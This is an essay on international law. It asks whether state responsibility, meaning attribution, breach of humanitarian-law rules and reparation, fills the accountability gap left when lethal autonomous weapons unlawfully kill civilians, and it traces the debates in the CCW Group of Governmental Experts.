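# State responsibility as accountability for autonomous weapons

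## The accountability gap and the answer from state responsibility

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Navies have long used defensive versions such as the Dutch Goalkeeper and the American Phalanx, which compare incoming objects with a library of threat patterns and fire at those that match. More recently, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that a Turkish munition called the Kargu II was used there in 2020. Its programming let it attack targets without a data link to its operator.

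Like any weapon, an autonomous weapon can kill civilians unlawfully. Many writers fear that it may then be impossible to hold anybody to account, which they call an accountability gap. A common reply is that there is no gap, because the state whose forces used the weapon is responsible under existing international law.

The fear of an accountability gap comes from criminal law, because a war crime requires a person with a guilty mind. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) describe two cases in which a court could convict someone who develops or uses an autonomous weapon. The person either intends to attack people or objects that the law protects, or knows that the weapon will cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage. Lawyers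 still disagree about whether recklessness would be enough.

An autonomous weapon can cause deaths that fit neither case. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines a military base near a front line, guarded by a system that can fire on people as well as missiles. Its programmers have set it to look for anyone who carries a weapon, comes within a certain distance and ignores warnings. One night an armed group attacks a village a few kilometres away. The villagers flee across the fields towards the base, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to the warning lights and loudspeakers. In one version, the system needs no human confirmation and opens fire. Nobody on the base wanted to kill villagers or knew that the people in the fields were villagers.

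A prosecutor would have little basis for a case, because the weapon has no intentions and cannot stand trial, and the commander may have fielded a system that had passed every test. Geiss (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, added a practical difficulty, which is that the complexity of these systems may make it hard to prove what went wrong. Docherty (2016), in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, told governments on behalf of Human Rights Watch that holding individuals accountable for violations is a fundamental principle of international law, and warned that weapons with no human in the loop could create an accountability gap.

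International law also recognises wrongs by the state itself. Under the law of state responsibility, a state commits an "internationally wrongful act" when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make reparation for the injury. The standard statement of this law is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 (the ILC Articles).

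The law of state responsibility covers much more than the law of war crimes. Bo and colleagues describe the two as nested categories. War crimes are the serious violations of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing the conduct of armed conflict. All violations of IHL by a state, serious or not, belong to the larger class of internationally wrongful acts. A state can therefore be responsible for an attack that no court could treat as a crime by any individual.

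### The debate in Geneva

Governments have argued about these questions mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The GGE decides by consensus, so its reports contain only statements that no participating government was willing to block. In the first session of 2022, Russia's objections kept the group from adopting even an agenda.

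The answer from state responsibility predates the GGE. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch government's Advisory Council on International Affairs, has a section headed "A shift in accountability instead of an accountability gap". The report spends about three pages on criminal liability and then roughly one on state responsibility, which is fairly representative of the attention the two subjects received at the time.

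Geiss, a professor of international law at Glasgow, gave the first careful account of state responsibility as an answer to the accountability gap in a paper for the last of the informal meetings. He observed that most ways of holding someone accountable require control or foresight, and that more autonomy in a weapon means less of both. He nevertheless denied that the resulting gap was "insurmountable", especially for states. If a soldier of state A decides to send a robot on a combat mission, everything the robot does is attributable to state A. Geiss found it harder to determine whether the robot's conduct breaches a rule, because some rules of IHL may require fault, and a robot cannot be at fault. He concluded that it "may be impossible to establish or prove state responsibility" in some cases, and he proposed two additions to the law. States could accept liability without proof of fault,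 as they already do for damage by space objects, or they could specify what they must do to reduce the risks before they deploy the weapon.

The American delegation was more confident at the GGE's first session. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) opens by calling the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons, and its last section deals with accountability. The delegation reasoned that machines are neither states nor persons in law, so the only question is how the established principles of state and individual responsibility apply to those who use them. On this view, states are responsible for the acts of members of their armed forces, including their use of weapons with autonomous functions. A state may ensure accountability through investigations, criminal or civil liability and military discipline, among other means. Individuals answer for their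 own decisions according to their role, and people who do wrong while developing or testing a weapon could face proceedings at least under domestic law.

In the same section, however, the delegation wrote that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions are not violations of the law of war", even when they kill civilians. It called the standard of care that armed forces owe to civilians a complex question without a simple answer, and said commanders must be judged on the information they had at the time. The United States affirmed that a state is responsible for how its forces use autonomous weapons, but did not claim that a state is responsible for every civilian such a weapon wrongly kills. Its paper contains nothing about reparation.

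Delegations left the 2017 session divided. According to ICT4Peace (2025), a foundation that followed the talks, some feared an accountability gap, while others thought state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility were together sufficient because humans still develop, acquire and deploy the weapons. In the group's report for that year, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states are responsible for deploying any new weapon system in armed conflict and must ensure accountability for lethal action by weapons their forces use.

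In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, two of which concern accountability. Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under principle (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons in accordance with applicable international law, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control. None of the eleven mentions internationally wrongful acts or reparation.

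Richard Moyes wrote *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy. He found principle (d) somewhat useful as a reply to those who think that autonomy necessarily produces an accountability gap. On his reading, if accountability fails, the fault lies in how people have organised the use of the weapon, not in the technology. But he thought that a better version of the worry survives. An institution might authorise a weapon to act so broadly that the commander is formally accountable for results they had no reasonable influence over. In time, accountability and responsibility could spread so widely through the system that "neither really fall anywhere at all".

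Bo and colleagues distinguish two senses of "responsibility", which explains why the principles settle so little. Forward-looking responsibility concerns what people must do to comply with the law, and backward-looking responsibility concerns who answers for a violation and with what consequences. The GGE had mostly discussed the first. When it concluded in 2019 that states, parties to conflicts and individuals "remain at all times responsible for adhering to their obligations", it was restating a duty to comply. In a 2023 post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the SIPRI researchers complained that delegations had treated the backward-looking question only superficially. They considered this a serious omission because states already have a duty to prevent and suppress violations of IHL.

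State responsibility in the backward-looking sense entered a consensus text in July 2022, when the GGE recognised that "every internationally wrongful act of a State", including acts that might involve these weapons, "entails international responsibility of that State". Lutiana Valadares Fernandes Barbosa and Gustavo Macedo explained the sentence's origins in Völkerrechtsblog's *What Have the Recent UN Attempts to Regulate Lethal Autonomous Weapons Brought?* (2022). They wrote that the subject had seldom come up at earlier meetings because discussion centred on individuals. Shortly before the session, the UN's disarmament research institute drew attention to it in a guide to the proposals under discussion, UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022). Cuba and France then raised it during the session.

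Barbosa and Macedo report that three written contributions, from opposite sides of the debate, also stressed the point. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), which proposed principles and practices rather than a treaty. Ten delegations, among them Argentina, Nigeria, the Philippines and the State of Palestine, submitted a "Roadmap Towards New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems". The third was a working paper from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries. When the chair put a paragraph on state responsibility into his draft report, delegations received it well.

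Argentina suggested adding language on the responsibility of states for non-state actors, but the group kept to the general statement. The difference matters because armed groups can also obtain autonomous weapons, and the adopted paragraph covers only the wrongful acts of states.

Barbosa and Macedo called the GGE's statement the main breakthrough of the meeting, but the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, which they quote, dismissed the whole report as "hollowed out". The wording suggests a modest achievement. It repeats the first of the ILC Articles almost exactly and adds a reference to autonomous weapons. It is also conditional, holding a state responsible if it has committed a wrongful act, so governments can all accept it even if they disagree completely about when a killing by an autonomous weapon is a wrongful act. The statement does exclude the position that autonomy in a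 weapon takes the state's conduct outside the ordinary law of responsibility.

### Two claims about state responsibility

Two different claims appear in the history of the 2022 paragraph. The first is that state responsibility *applies* to harm by autonomous weapons, and the second is that it *suffices*, leaving no accountability gap. Writers often move from the first claim to the second, which is far stronger. A rule can apply to a whole class of cases yet rarely lead to a finding against anyone, as the American remarks about malfunctions show.

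Supporters of a new treaty accept the first claim. The ten delegations' Roadmap called for a new protocol and also stressed state responsibility. The Non-Aligned Movement did the same in 2022, and Reaching Critical Will recorded the movement's support for a legally binding instrument as early as 2017. These governments see state responsibility as one part of an adequate regime and do not deny that there is a gap.

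A government can also have confidence in existing law in general without being committed to the second claim. The Netherlands told the GGE in 2019, in a statement on legal challenges, that "the existing legal framework suffices". By 2024 it wanted a legally binding instrument that would explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law and further regulate the others. Switzerland, which had submitted a paper on a "compliance-based" approach in 2017, told the UN that it also supported negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and regulations (Switzerland 2024). Finland, which co-wrote a 2018 paper with Estonia on categorising these weapons, was seeking an international instrument too, but would have accepted one that was only politically binding.

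The six countries behind the 2022 principles have themselves moved towards written rules. In 2024 they submitted "Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems" with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Czechia joined as the eleventh sponsor of the 2025 version, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. According to their subtitle, the draft articles set out "prohibitions and other regulatory measures" on the basis of IHL. Canada, one of the eleven sponsors, has expressed a concern close to that of the critics. In its 2024 submission to the UN, it opposed fully autonomous weapons partly because they would make responsibility for decisions "difficult to trace".

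The claim of sufficiency has defenders, but they mean different things by it. Since 2018 the GGE has listed among its policy options the view that no further legal measures are necessary because IHL already applies in full. Some delegations repeated this view in 2024, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary* (2024). They were speaking mainly about the rules on how to fight, and much less about what happens after someone breaks them. In the same session's discussion of accountability, delegations made several proposals to add language on state responsibility to the chair's draft, which had none. The participants whom ICT4Peace described in 2017 thought that state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility were sufficient *together*. Pacholska argues that artificial intelligence creates no problem peculiar to the law of state responsibility, and that the difficulties that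 arise come from old weaknesses in IHL. She accepts that a "responsibility gap" exists, but locates it elsewhere than most commentators do.

None of these positions implies that state responsibility closes the gap alone, but it must do so to answer the original worry. In the case of the villagers, the worry is that no individual has the guilty mind that a conviction requires. Individual responsibility is then unavailable, which leaves only the responsibility of the state.

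### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the stronger claim rests on four premises:

1. The use of the weapon is attributable to the state.
2. The harm that results breaches an international obligation of that state.
3. The state must therefore make reparation for the injury.
4. Responsibility of this kind amounts to accountability.

If all four premises hold, a state is always accountable for unlawful harm by its autonomous weapons, even when no individual involved has committed a crime. The argument depends on all four, but the documents from Geneva support some much more strongly than others.

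The first premise has the strongest support. The United States derived it from the general rule about members of the armed forces, and Geiss saw no particular legal difficulty in it as long as humans decide on deployment. Both treat the weapon as an instrument. The state is responsible for a soldier's or commander's decision to use it, and the weapon's autonomy does not make that decision any less the state's. Some scholars cited by Pacholska have denied that a state can be responsible for a fully autonomous machine it does not directly and effectively control. Their objection holds only if the machine is seen as an actor whose conduct must be attributed separately. Argentina's proposal shows the limit of the premise, since the link to a state may be missing when a rebel force or militia launches the weapon.

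Much more depends on the second premise. The accountability gap is by definition a gap in accountability for *unlawful* harm, and a malfunction or an honest mistake puts in doubt whether the state has acted unlawfully. If the shooting of the villagers was a mere accident in the American sense, a defender of the argument can reply that there was no violation, and so nothing for which anyone escaped responsibility. The villagers' families would have reason to find this unsatisfying, since the reply removes the gap by reclassifying the deaths. Geiss's remark about fault raises a further problem for the argument. State responsibility looked promising because it seemed not to require a guilty mind. If a breach of the rule against attacking civilians requires intent or negligence by someone acting for the state, the argument faces the same obstacle that defeated the prosecutor. Much of the dispute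 therefore depends on the tests for attribution and breach.

The third premise is correct as a statement of law. A responsible state owes restitution, compensation or satisfaction, which can take the form of an apology. However, GGE documents contain little about these remedies. The 2022 sentence affirms the state's responsibility "in accordance with international law" but does not specify what the state then owes. A duty to repair also does not guarantee repair, and the duty has no practical effect until someone establishes the breach.

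Unlike the first three premises, the fourth cannot be settled by any legal source, because it depends on what one wants accountability for. Docherty held that an individual should answer for a violation, and anyone who agrees can accept the first three premises and still see a gap. Bo and colleagues describe the two bodies of law as complementary, with different functions: state responsibility is collective, while criminal law singles out the people who did wrong. On that view, compensation from the state and the conviction of a commander are not substitutes for each other. Someone who cares mainly that the injured receive acknowledgement and redress from a party that could have prevented the harm has much less reason to object to the premise.

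## When harm by an autonomous weapon is a state's wrongful act

Attribution and breach, the first two premises of the argument from state responsibility, are the two elements of an internationally wrongful act under Article 2 of the ILC Articles. The conduct may be an action or an omission. Boutin points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that damage is not an element. A state can commit a wrongful act that injures nobody, and it can also cause great harm without committing one.

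Suppose state A is at war with state B. A's army launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It is meant to attack armoured vehicles, but it hits a bus and kills 12 civilians. The commander may have carelessly chosen an area full of civilian traffic, or the army may have used the munition despite knowing of a defect that makes it confuse buses with troop carriers. The munition may also have malfunctioned in a way nobody could have foreseen, or a hacker may have interfered with it.

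### Attribution to the state

A state can act only through people, so the ILC Articles specify whose conduct counts as the state's. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or position. Soldiers are organs of their state, so launching the munition is an act of state A, whatever went wrong afterwards. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If the operator ignored orders to keep the munition away from the main road, the launch is still A's act.

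A special rule for armed conflict goes at least as far. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, a party to a conflict is "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, notes that the article repeats a 1907 rule almost word for word. Some commentators think it covers even what soldiers do as private individuals, which Article 7 does not cover. Frits Kalshoven reasoned that soldiers at war are more likely than other officials to end up in situations where it is unclear whether they are acting officially or privately. On this reading, A would be responsible even if a soldier had launched the munition to settle a private grudge.

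The link to the state is weaker if a militia launches the munition. Article 8 covers private persons only when they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and international courts have disagreed about how much control this takes. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) required "effective control", meaning that the state must have directed or enforced the specific violations. In 1999, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control", meaning that the state helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, prefers the tribunal's test, because opaque algorithms and weakening human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation. However, the ICJ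 declined to apply that test to state responsibility in its 2007 Bosnia genocide judgment, so a claimant could not safely rely on it. If A had merely supplied the munition to the militia, the attack on the bus would probably not be A's act. Article 16, on aiding a wrongful act, would not apply either, since it covers only aid to another state.

### The machine's act or the human decision

All of these rules concern people, and some scholars have doubted whether they cover harm that a machine causes once it is beyond human control. Pacholska cites J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel (2016) for this doubt. Jaemin Lee considers the matter unsettled. In a passage that Rohit Gupta discusses in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Lee makes state responsibility depend on "the final conclusion of this question of the nature of AI". He worries that AI systems may eventually become independent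 enough to demand legal personality, and that it would then be problematic to hold responsible an owner who neither knew of nor controlled what the system did.

Boutin starts from a similar worry but reaches a different conclusion. She holds that the law of state responsibility recognises only human conduct, and that this conduct must have caused the breach or contributed to it. She then looks for the relevant human conduct in four scenarios:

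- An operator directly controls the system. The operator's own conduct is attributable to the state.
- The system works autonomously once someone has activated it, as air defences do in automatic mode. The relevant conduct is the decision to deploy it and to set the limits within which it may attack.
- The system recommends targets and an operator decides. If the operator has no real chance to assess the recommendations, the relevant conduct is the decision to adopt and deploy the system.
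- A future system is independent of human control and perhaps even sentient. The link to any human conduct may then be too weak.

For the last scenario, Boutin suggests treating the system as an agent acting under the state's direction or control, within the meaning of Article 8. She finds this problematic because it implies that machines are independent agents, and she would rather preserve the role of humans. Verfassungsblog wrongly describes her as absolving the state in this scenario. She concludes that wrongful conduct involving military AI is attributable to the state and that there is no gap in state responsibility.

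Gaeta rejects the requirement of a causal link. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the rules on attribution, described attribution as a "normative" operation that has nothing to do with natural causality, and the International Law Commission adopted his view. A soldier's act is the state's act because a legal rule attributes it to the state based on the soldier's function. Gaeta also finds the four scenarios inconsistent. If the decision to deploy an air defence system is a sufficient cause of what the system later does, the decision to deploy a more advanced weapon should be too.

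On her own account, an autonomous weapon is only a means of warfare, and the state's act is the attack that its soldiers launch with it. Anything the weapon hits during the attack, for whatever reason, is part of that act. She contrasts this with the duty to rescue people at sea. Treaties address that duty to the master of a ship, so there is debate about whether it applies to ships with nobody on board. The IHL rules on attacks bind the parties to the conflict directly, so a state cannot escape them by removing the human.

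Pacholska likewise relies on a human act under existing law, the commander's decision to use the weapon. For "fully autonomous" weapons, by which she means learning systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework, she proposes that states treat the weapon itself as a state agent, so that its conduct would be attributable to them. She bases this on an ICJ opinion that defined an agent of the United Nations broadly as any person through whom the organisation acts. She wants to be fair to commanders, who might otherwise face discipline or prosecution because a weapon that had passed its legal review malfunctioned. She offers this as a proposal for future law and says that no such weapons exist. Journalists and manufacturers use the label more loosely. Sari, in *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, discusses a press report that Ukraine tested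 "fully autonomous" drones against Russian soldiers in 2024, but a drone that finds its own targets is not fully autonomous in Pacholska's sense unless it can also rewrite its own rules.

*Accountability* (2020), a chapter in McFarland's book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, also finds that autonomy would not greatly affect how the law of state responsibility works. Its summary states this generally and does not specify whether the conduct attributed to the state is the machine's act or the human decision. McFarland doubts that state responsibility would be enough to restrain violations, but this doubt concerns its effects rather than attribution.

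The first premise therefore holds for any weapon that a state's own forces launch today. Boutin, Gaeta and Pacholska would all attribute the attack on the bus to state A without needing to treat the munition as an actor. But they describe the state's conduct differently. Gaeta describes it as an attack that struck a bus, which looks like a breach of the rule against attacking civilians. Pacholska describes it as a decision to use a munition against armoured vehicles, which leaves open what was wrong with the decision.

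### Fault and mistake in the rules on attacks

The ILC Articles do not require a state to have been at fault, but the rule it breached may. Genocide, for example, requires intent. Whether state A has committed a wrongful act therefore depends on what IHL's rules on attacks require, which varies from rule to rule.

The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics with a view to avoiding or minimising civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. An attacker who takes every feasible precaution and is still mistaken does not breach the rule. The commander breached it by carelessly sending the munition over a busy road, so A is responsible even though nobody wanted to hit a bus. A war crimes prosecution might well fail on the same facts.

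Autonomy can make this duty harder to meet. Pacholska endorses the view that commanders cannot lawfully use a weapon unless they can foresee that it will engage only lawful targets. In one version of her villagers case, the system fired without human confirmation, and she finds a breach because more verification was plainly feasible. In another version, human sentries looked at the approaching group and honestly judged it hostile, and the commander authorised fire. She finds no breach in that version if no other precaution was feasible.

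Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information available, so the 12 deaths do not by themselves prove a breach. The rule also does not fit the bus strike well, because the munition struck the bus as its target, and the passengers did not die as a side effect of an attack on an armoured vehicle. A commander could count the risk of such errors among the expected harms, but only if a reasonable commander would have had reason to expect them.

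Distinction, the hardest of the three, requires the parties to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Lawyers disagree about whether a mistaken attack on civilians breaches it. Some read the rule as purely objective, because Additional Protocol I requires wilfulness for the grave breach of attacking civilians but not in the basic rule. Gaeta agrees, holding that even an honest and reasonable mistake does not excuse the state. Others argue that to "direct" an attack at civilians implies some intent, which such a mistake negates.

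Pacholska finds modest support for the second view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies ever empowered to judge states for violations of IHL, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no evidence of an intention to target civilians or of other unlawful conduct. In 2017 the High Court in London, ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described distinction as a prohibition of intentional attacks on civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also interpreted the rule as requiring intent. States often compensate the victims of mistakes without admitting responsibility, but she gives this little weight because they do the same after obvious violations.

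This evidence makes the second view defensible, as she says, but does not settle the matter. The High Court's remark may not have been necessary to its decision, and three states are not many. The Claims Commission also mentioned indiscriminate attacks as a separate kind of unlawful act. An attacker can therefore violate IHL without intending to hit civilians, for example by using a weapon that cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier in a place where both are present. The same weapon might be lawful in an area where the attacker knows there are no civilians. On either view, a careless mistake does not protect the attacker, because the mistake must be reasonable as well as honest.

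### Harm without a wrong

The disagreement about distinction matters most when a malfunction is unforeseeable. Suppose the munition had passed demanding tests, the army had good reason to believe there were no civilians in the area, and the commander limited the attack to half an hour. But the bus had taken a wrong turn, and a fault that no test could have revealed made the munition classify it as an armoured vehicle. The launch is attributable to state A, but A took every feasible precaution and expected no civilian harm, so it breached neither the rule on precautions nor the rule on proportionality.

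The remaining question is whether A breached the rule of distinction. In Gaeta's view it did, because it attacked civilians. But if honest and reasonable mistakes are not breaches, and if a malfunction counts as such a mistake, A has done nothing legally wrong and no state is responsible for the twelve deaths. Pacholska locates the responsibility gap here, and she argues that it would be the same if human sentries had supplied the wrong information. She is less sure how to classify errors by AI. Lawyers have traditionally not regarded harm from a technical error as a breach of IHL, and the American delegation told the GGE the same about equipment malfunctions. Pacholska warns that treating every failure of a military AI system this way could be troublesome.

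Even on the objective reading, A could plead force majeure. Article 23 of the ILC Articles excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. A state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it assumed the risk. Pacholska writes that a simple mechanical malfunction, unlike a design failure, usually qualifies, while Gaeta thinks the conditions would not be easy to meet. A fin that snaps in flight is a more natural case of force majeure than a classifier that makes an error. Everyone who fields a learning system knows that it will sometimes make errors, even if nobody can predict which ones, so the state has arguably assumed that risk.

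In any case, A cannot keep claiming that such a malfunction was unforeseeable. Identical munitions run the same software and are likely to share the flaw, so once A has investigated the destruction of the bus, or should have done so, the next such attack is foreseeable. Some critics conclude that states should accept liability for the first attack too, even without a breach, but that would require new law.

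### Breaches before the attack

In the case of the known defect, the people who know about it may not be the people who launch the weapon. Suppose that A's testing office found that the munition confused buses with troop carriers, and that A's procurement officials bought it anyway and did not warn the army. The commander's mistake may then have been honest and reasonable. But the testers and officials are state organs too, so their conduct is as attributable to A as the commander's. A court trying an individual, by contrast, must find the guilty act and the guilty mind in the same person.

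Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Boutin infers that states must design and train military AI to comply with IHL, and must stop or rethink development if the AI cannot comply. A state that buys a system must seek information from the supplier and run its own tests, and neither commercial secrecy nor technical complexity excuses it from doing so.

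A state that skips the legal review breaches Article 36 even if it never uses the weapon. This is the simplest breach to describe, but the United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol. The families of those killed on the bus would also have to connect the deaths to the missing review, since a state owes reparation only for injury that its wrongful act caused. The connection is stronger the more likely it is that a proper review would have exposed the defect.

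Lawyers often describe duties of this kind in terms of due diligence. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to European governments' legal advisers, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject described it as a standard of conduct (Ridings, 2025). A state must make its best possible efforts but need not guarantee a result. The effort required depends on the risk, the urgency, the available technology and the state's capabilities. She noted that the standard applies to common Article 1, and that the ICJ called it "stringent" in its opinion on climate change without explaining what that adds.

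The International Law Commission put due diligence on its programme in 2025, and its *Due diligence in international law* (2026) still describes the topic as "work in progress". One open question is how due diligence relates to state responsibility. Ridings asked whether it indirectly reintroduces the requirement of fault that the Commission had discarded from the ILC Articles. When the Commission debated her first report in July 2026, Mario Oyarzábal, one of its members, agreed with her that it was too early to say whether due diligence belongs to the obligations themselves or to the rules on responsibility. He added in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026) that the apparent conflict between conduct and result disappears once a rule specifies the conduct that diligence requires, because that conduct is then the result the state owes.

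Verfassungsblog proposes due diligence as a fallback if attribution ever fails for a fully autonomous system. The state would then be responsible for failing to prevent the harm. Gupta concedes that a state could reply that it had made its best efforts or that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do. In the bus example, this leaves due diligence covering only the careless commander and the officials who hid the defect, whose conduct is attributable to A anyway. A would not be responsible for an unforeseeable malfunction, because a state that did everything it reasonably could has been diligent.

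### Interference by a hacker

If a hacker steered the munition into the bus, the launch is still an act of state A, but it is doubtful whether the attack on the bus is. Under Gaeta's formula, a state's act includes unintended hits "whatever their cause", so A would be responsible. But she developed the formula for weapons that fail, and a hacker who takes over a munition has arguably launched a new attack with somebody else's weapon. The attack would be B's act under Article 4 if the hacker served in B's armed forces, or under Article 8 if the hacker was a private person whom B instructed or controlled.

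State A may have committed a wrong of its own. If it launched a munition with a poorly secured data link, knowing that B was skilled at electronic warfare, it probably failed to take feasible precautions. Force majeure would not excuse A, since its own conduct would have contributed to the situation. If A had protected the munition as well as anyone could, its plea of force majeure would be stronger than in the malfunction case, because the event came from outside.

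The hacker may also have acted alone from a third state's territory. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) traces that state's duty to the ICJ's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, which held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A state breaches this duty only if it knew of the danger and could reasonably have acted against it, and governments still disagree about whether the duty is binding in cyberspace. If the third state knew nothing and A had secured its munition properly, no state is responsible for the deaths, though the hacker may be guilty of a crime.

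## Proving the breach and obtaining reparation

A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it, if it is continuing, and make reparation. An army whose munitions misidentify buses as troop carriers would at least have to withdraw the munitions until it had corrected the fault. Reparation takes three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation, for example by returning a seized ship, but it is impossible when a passenger has been killed. Compensation covers damage that can be valued in money, such as medical costs and a family's lost income. Satisfaction addresses injury that money does not repair, through an acknowledgement, an apology, an inquiry or disciplinary action against those at fault.

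The injured state is primarily the one entitled to bring a claim. Because the basic rules of IHL protect interests common to all states, Article 48 also lets other states demand that the violation stop and that the victims receive reparation. Zigane adds that these states may take lawful measures, such as suspending exports of autonomous weapons and their components. She finds them reluctant to do so because of their alliances and interests in the arms trade.

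Victims can rarely claim reparation themselves. The ILC Articles set out what states owe one another and leave open any rights that individuals may have. A government that takes up its citizens' case traditionally asserts its own right, so it decides whether to claim and how much to accept.

### Finding a court

The ICJ hears cases only between states, and only if both have consented. They can consent by special agreement, through a treaty clause, or by a standing declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. Fewer than half of UN members have made such a declaration, and of the Security Council's five permanent members only the United Kingdom has one in force. The Geneva Conventions contain no clause that sends disputes to the ICJ. A claimant must therefore often base its case on another treaty, and the court can then rule only on breaches of that treaty.

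The International Court of Justice can hear a claim against a state only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction. In June 1999 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda, Rwanda and Burundi over the same war. The case against Uganda went ahead because Uganda had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Congo withdrew the other two cases in 2001. It later sued Rwanda again, but the court dismissed that case in 2006 because Rwanda had not consented.

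Families could instead sue the foreign state in their own country's courts, but state immunity blocks most such suits. The leading case arose from claims by Italians who had been deported to Nazi Germany for forced labour or whose relatives German soldiers had massacred. Italian courts allowed the claims, and Germany took Italy to the ICJ. In 2012 the ICJ ruled for Germany, holding that a state keeps its immunity for what its armed forces do during an armed conflict, even in the country where the victims sue and even if the violations are grave. Italy's Constitutional Court refused to give effect to the ruling in 2014, and Ukraine's Supreme Court has denied Russia immunity since 2022. These courts are still exceptions, and a claimant who wins must then find assets that the law allows a court to seize.

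Some victims have no state willing to bring a claim for them. Their government may depend on the attacker for arms or money, or it may itself be the attacker. In Libya's civil war, for example, forces of the internationally recognised government reportedly used the Kargu II. If a government's use of such a weapon unlawfully kills its own citizens, no foreign state has suffered an injury, and other states would have to act out of a general interest in upholding the law.

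Human rights courts offer a partial way round this problem because individuals can bring cases there. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that attacks during the active fighting between Russia and Georgia in 2008 were largely outside its jurisdiction. It took a broader view in 2025, when it found Russia responsible for attacks in Ukraine up to September 2022. Russia had left the European human rights system before the 2025 ruling.

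### Evidence and system logs

A claimant who reaches a court must prove a breach, and the state that used the weapon holds most of the evidence. Wreckage and witnesses can show that a munition hit a bus, but they reveal little about the area the commander had set for the attack or the test results the army had seen. Even basic facts can be hard to establish. The UN panel that reported on the Kargu II did not establish whether the weapon had killed anyone.

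States have wide discretion over how they investigate their own forces, and they seldom publish their methods. Bo and colleagues report complaints that these investigations rely on poor records, favour military sources over civilian ones and too often conclude that a death was a regrettable accident. Outside investigators depend on the state's willingness to share information, unless they act under a binding Security Council decision.

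An autonomous weapon could make a breach easier to prove by keeping a log. The settings entered before launch would show how large an area and how long a flight the commander had authorised. Stored sensor images and classifications would show what the weapon had detected and how it had classified the object. Investigators could compare the software version with earlier test reports to find out whether the army knew of a defect, and a record of incoming commands might reveal a hacker. The American and British governments have both cited such records as an advantage of autonomy. In 2018 the United Kingdom told the GGE that there should be "an auditable trail of the decision makers" for any weapon it fields.

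With machine learning, logs may show investigators what went into a system and what came out, but not how it got from one to the other. To decide state responsibility, a court needs that explanation less than it needs to know whether the army had reason to expect the error, and the best evidence of that is in test reports, legal reviews and procurement files. A more basic difficulty is that a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, and its log may be destroyed too if it was flying without a data link. The ability to fly without one is one of the main reasons for making these weapons autonomous.

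Governments argued about such records at the GGE's last session, in September 2026. The July draft of the group's report required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged governments to keep this requirement. According to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mexico, Peru and Spain supported traceability, and Mexico linked it expressly to accountability.

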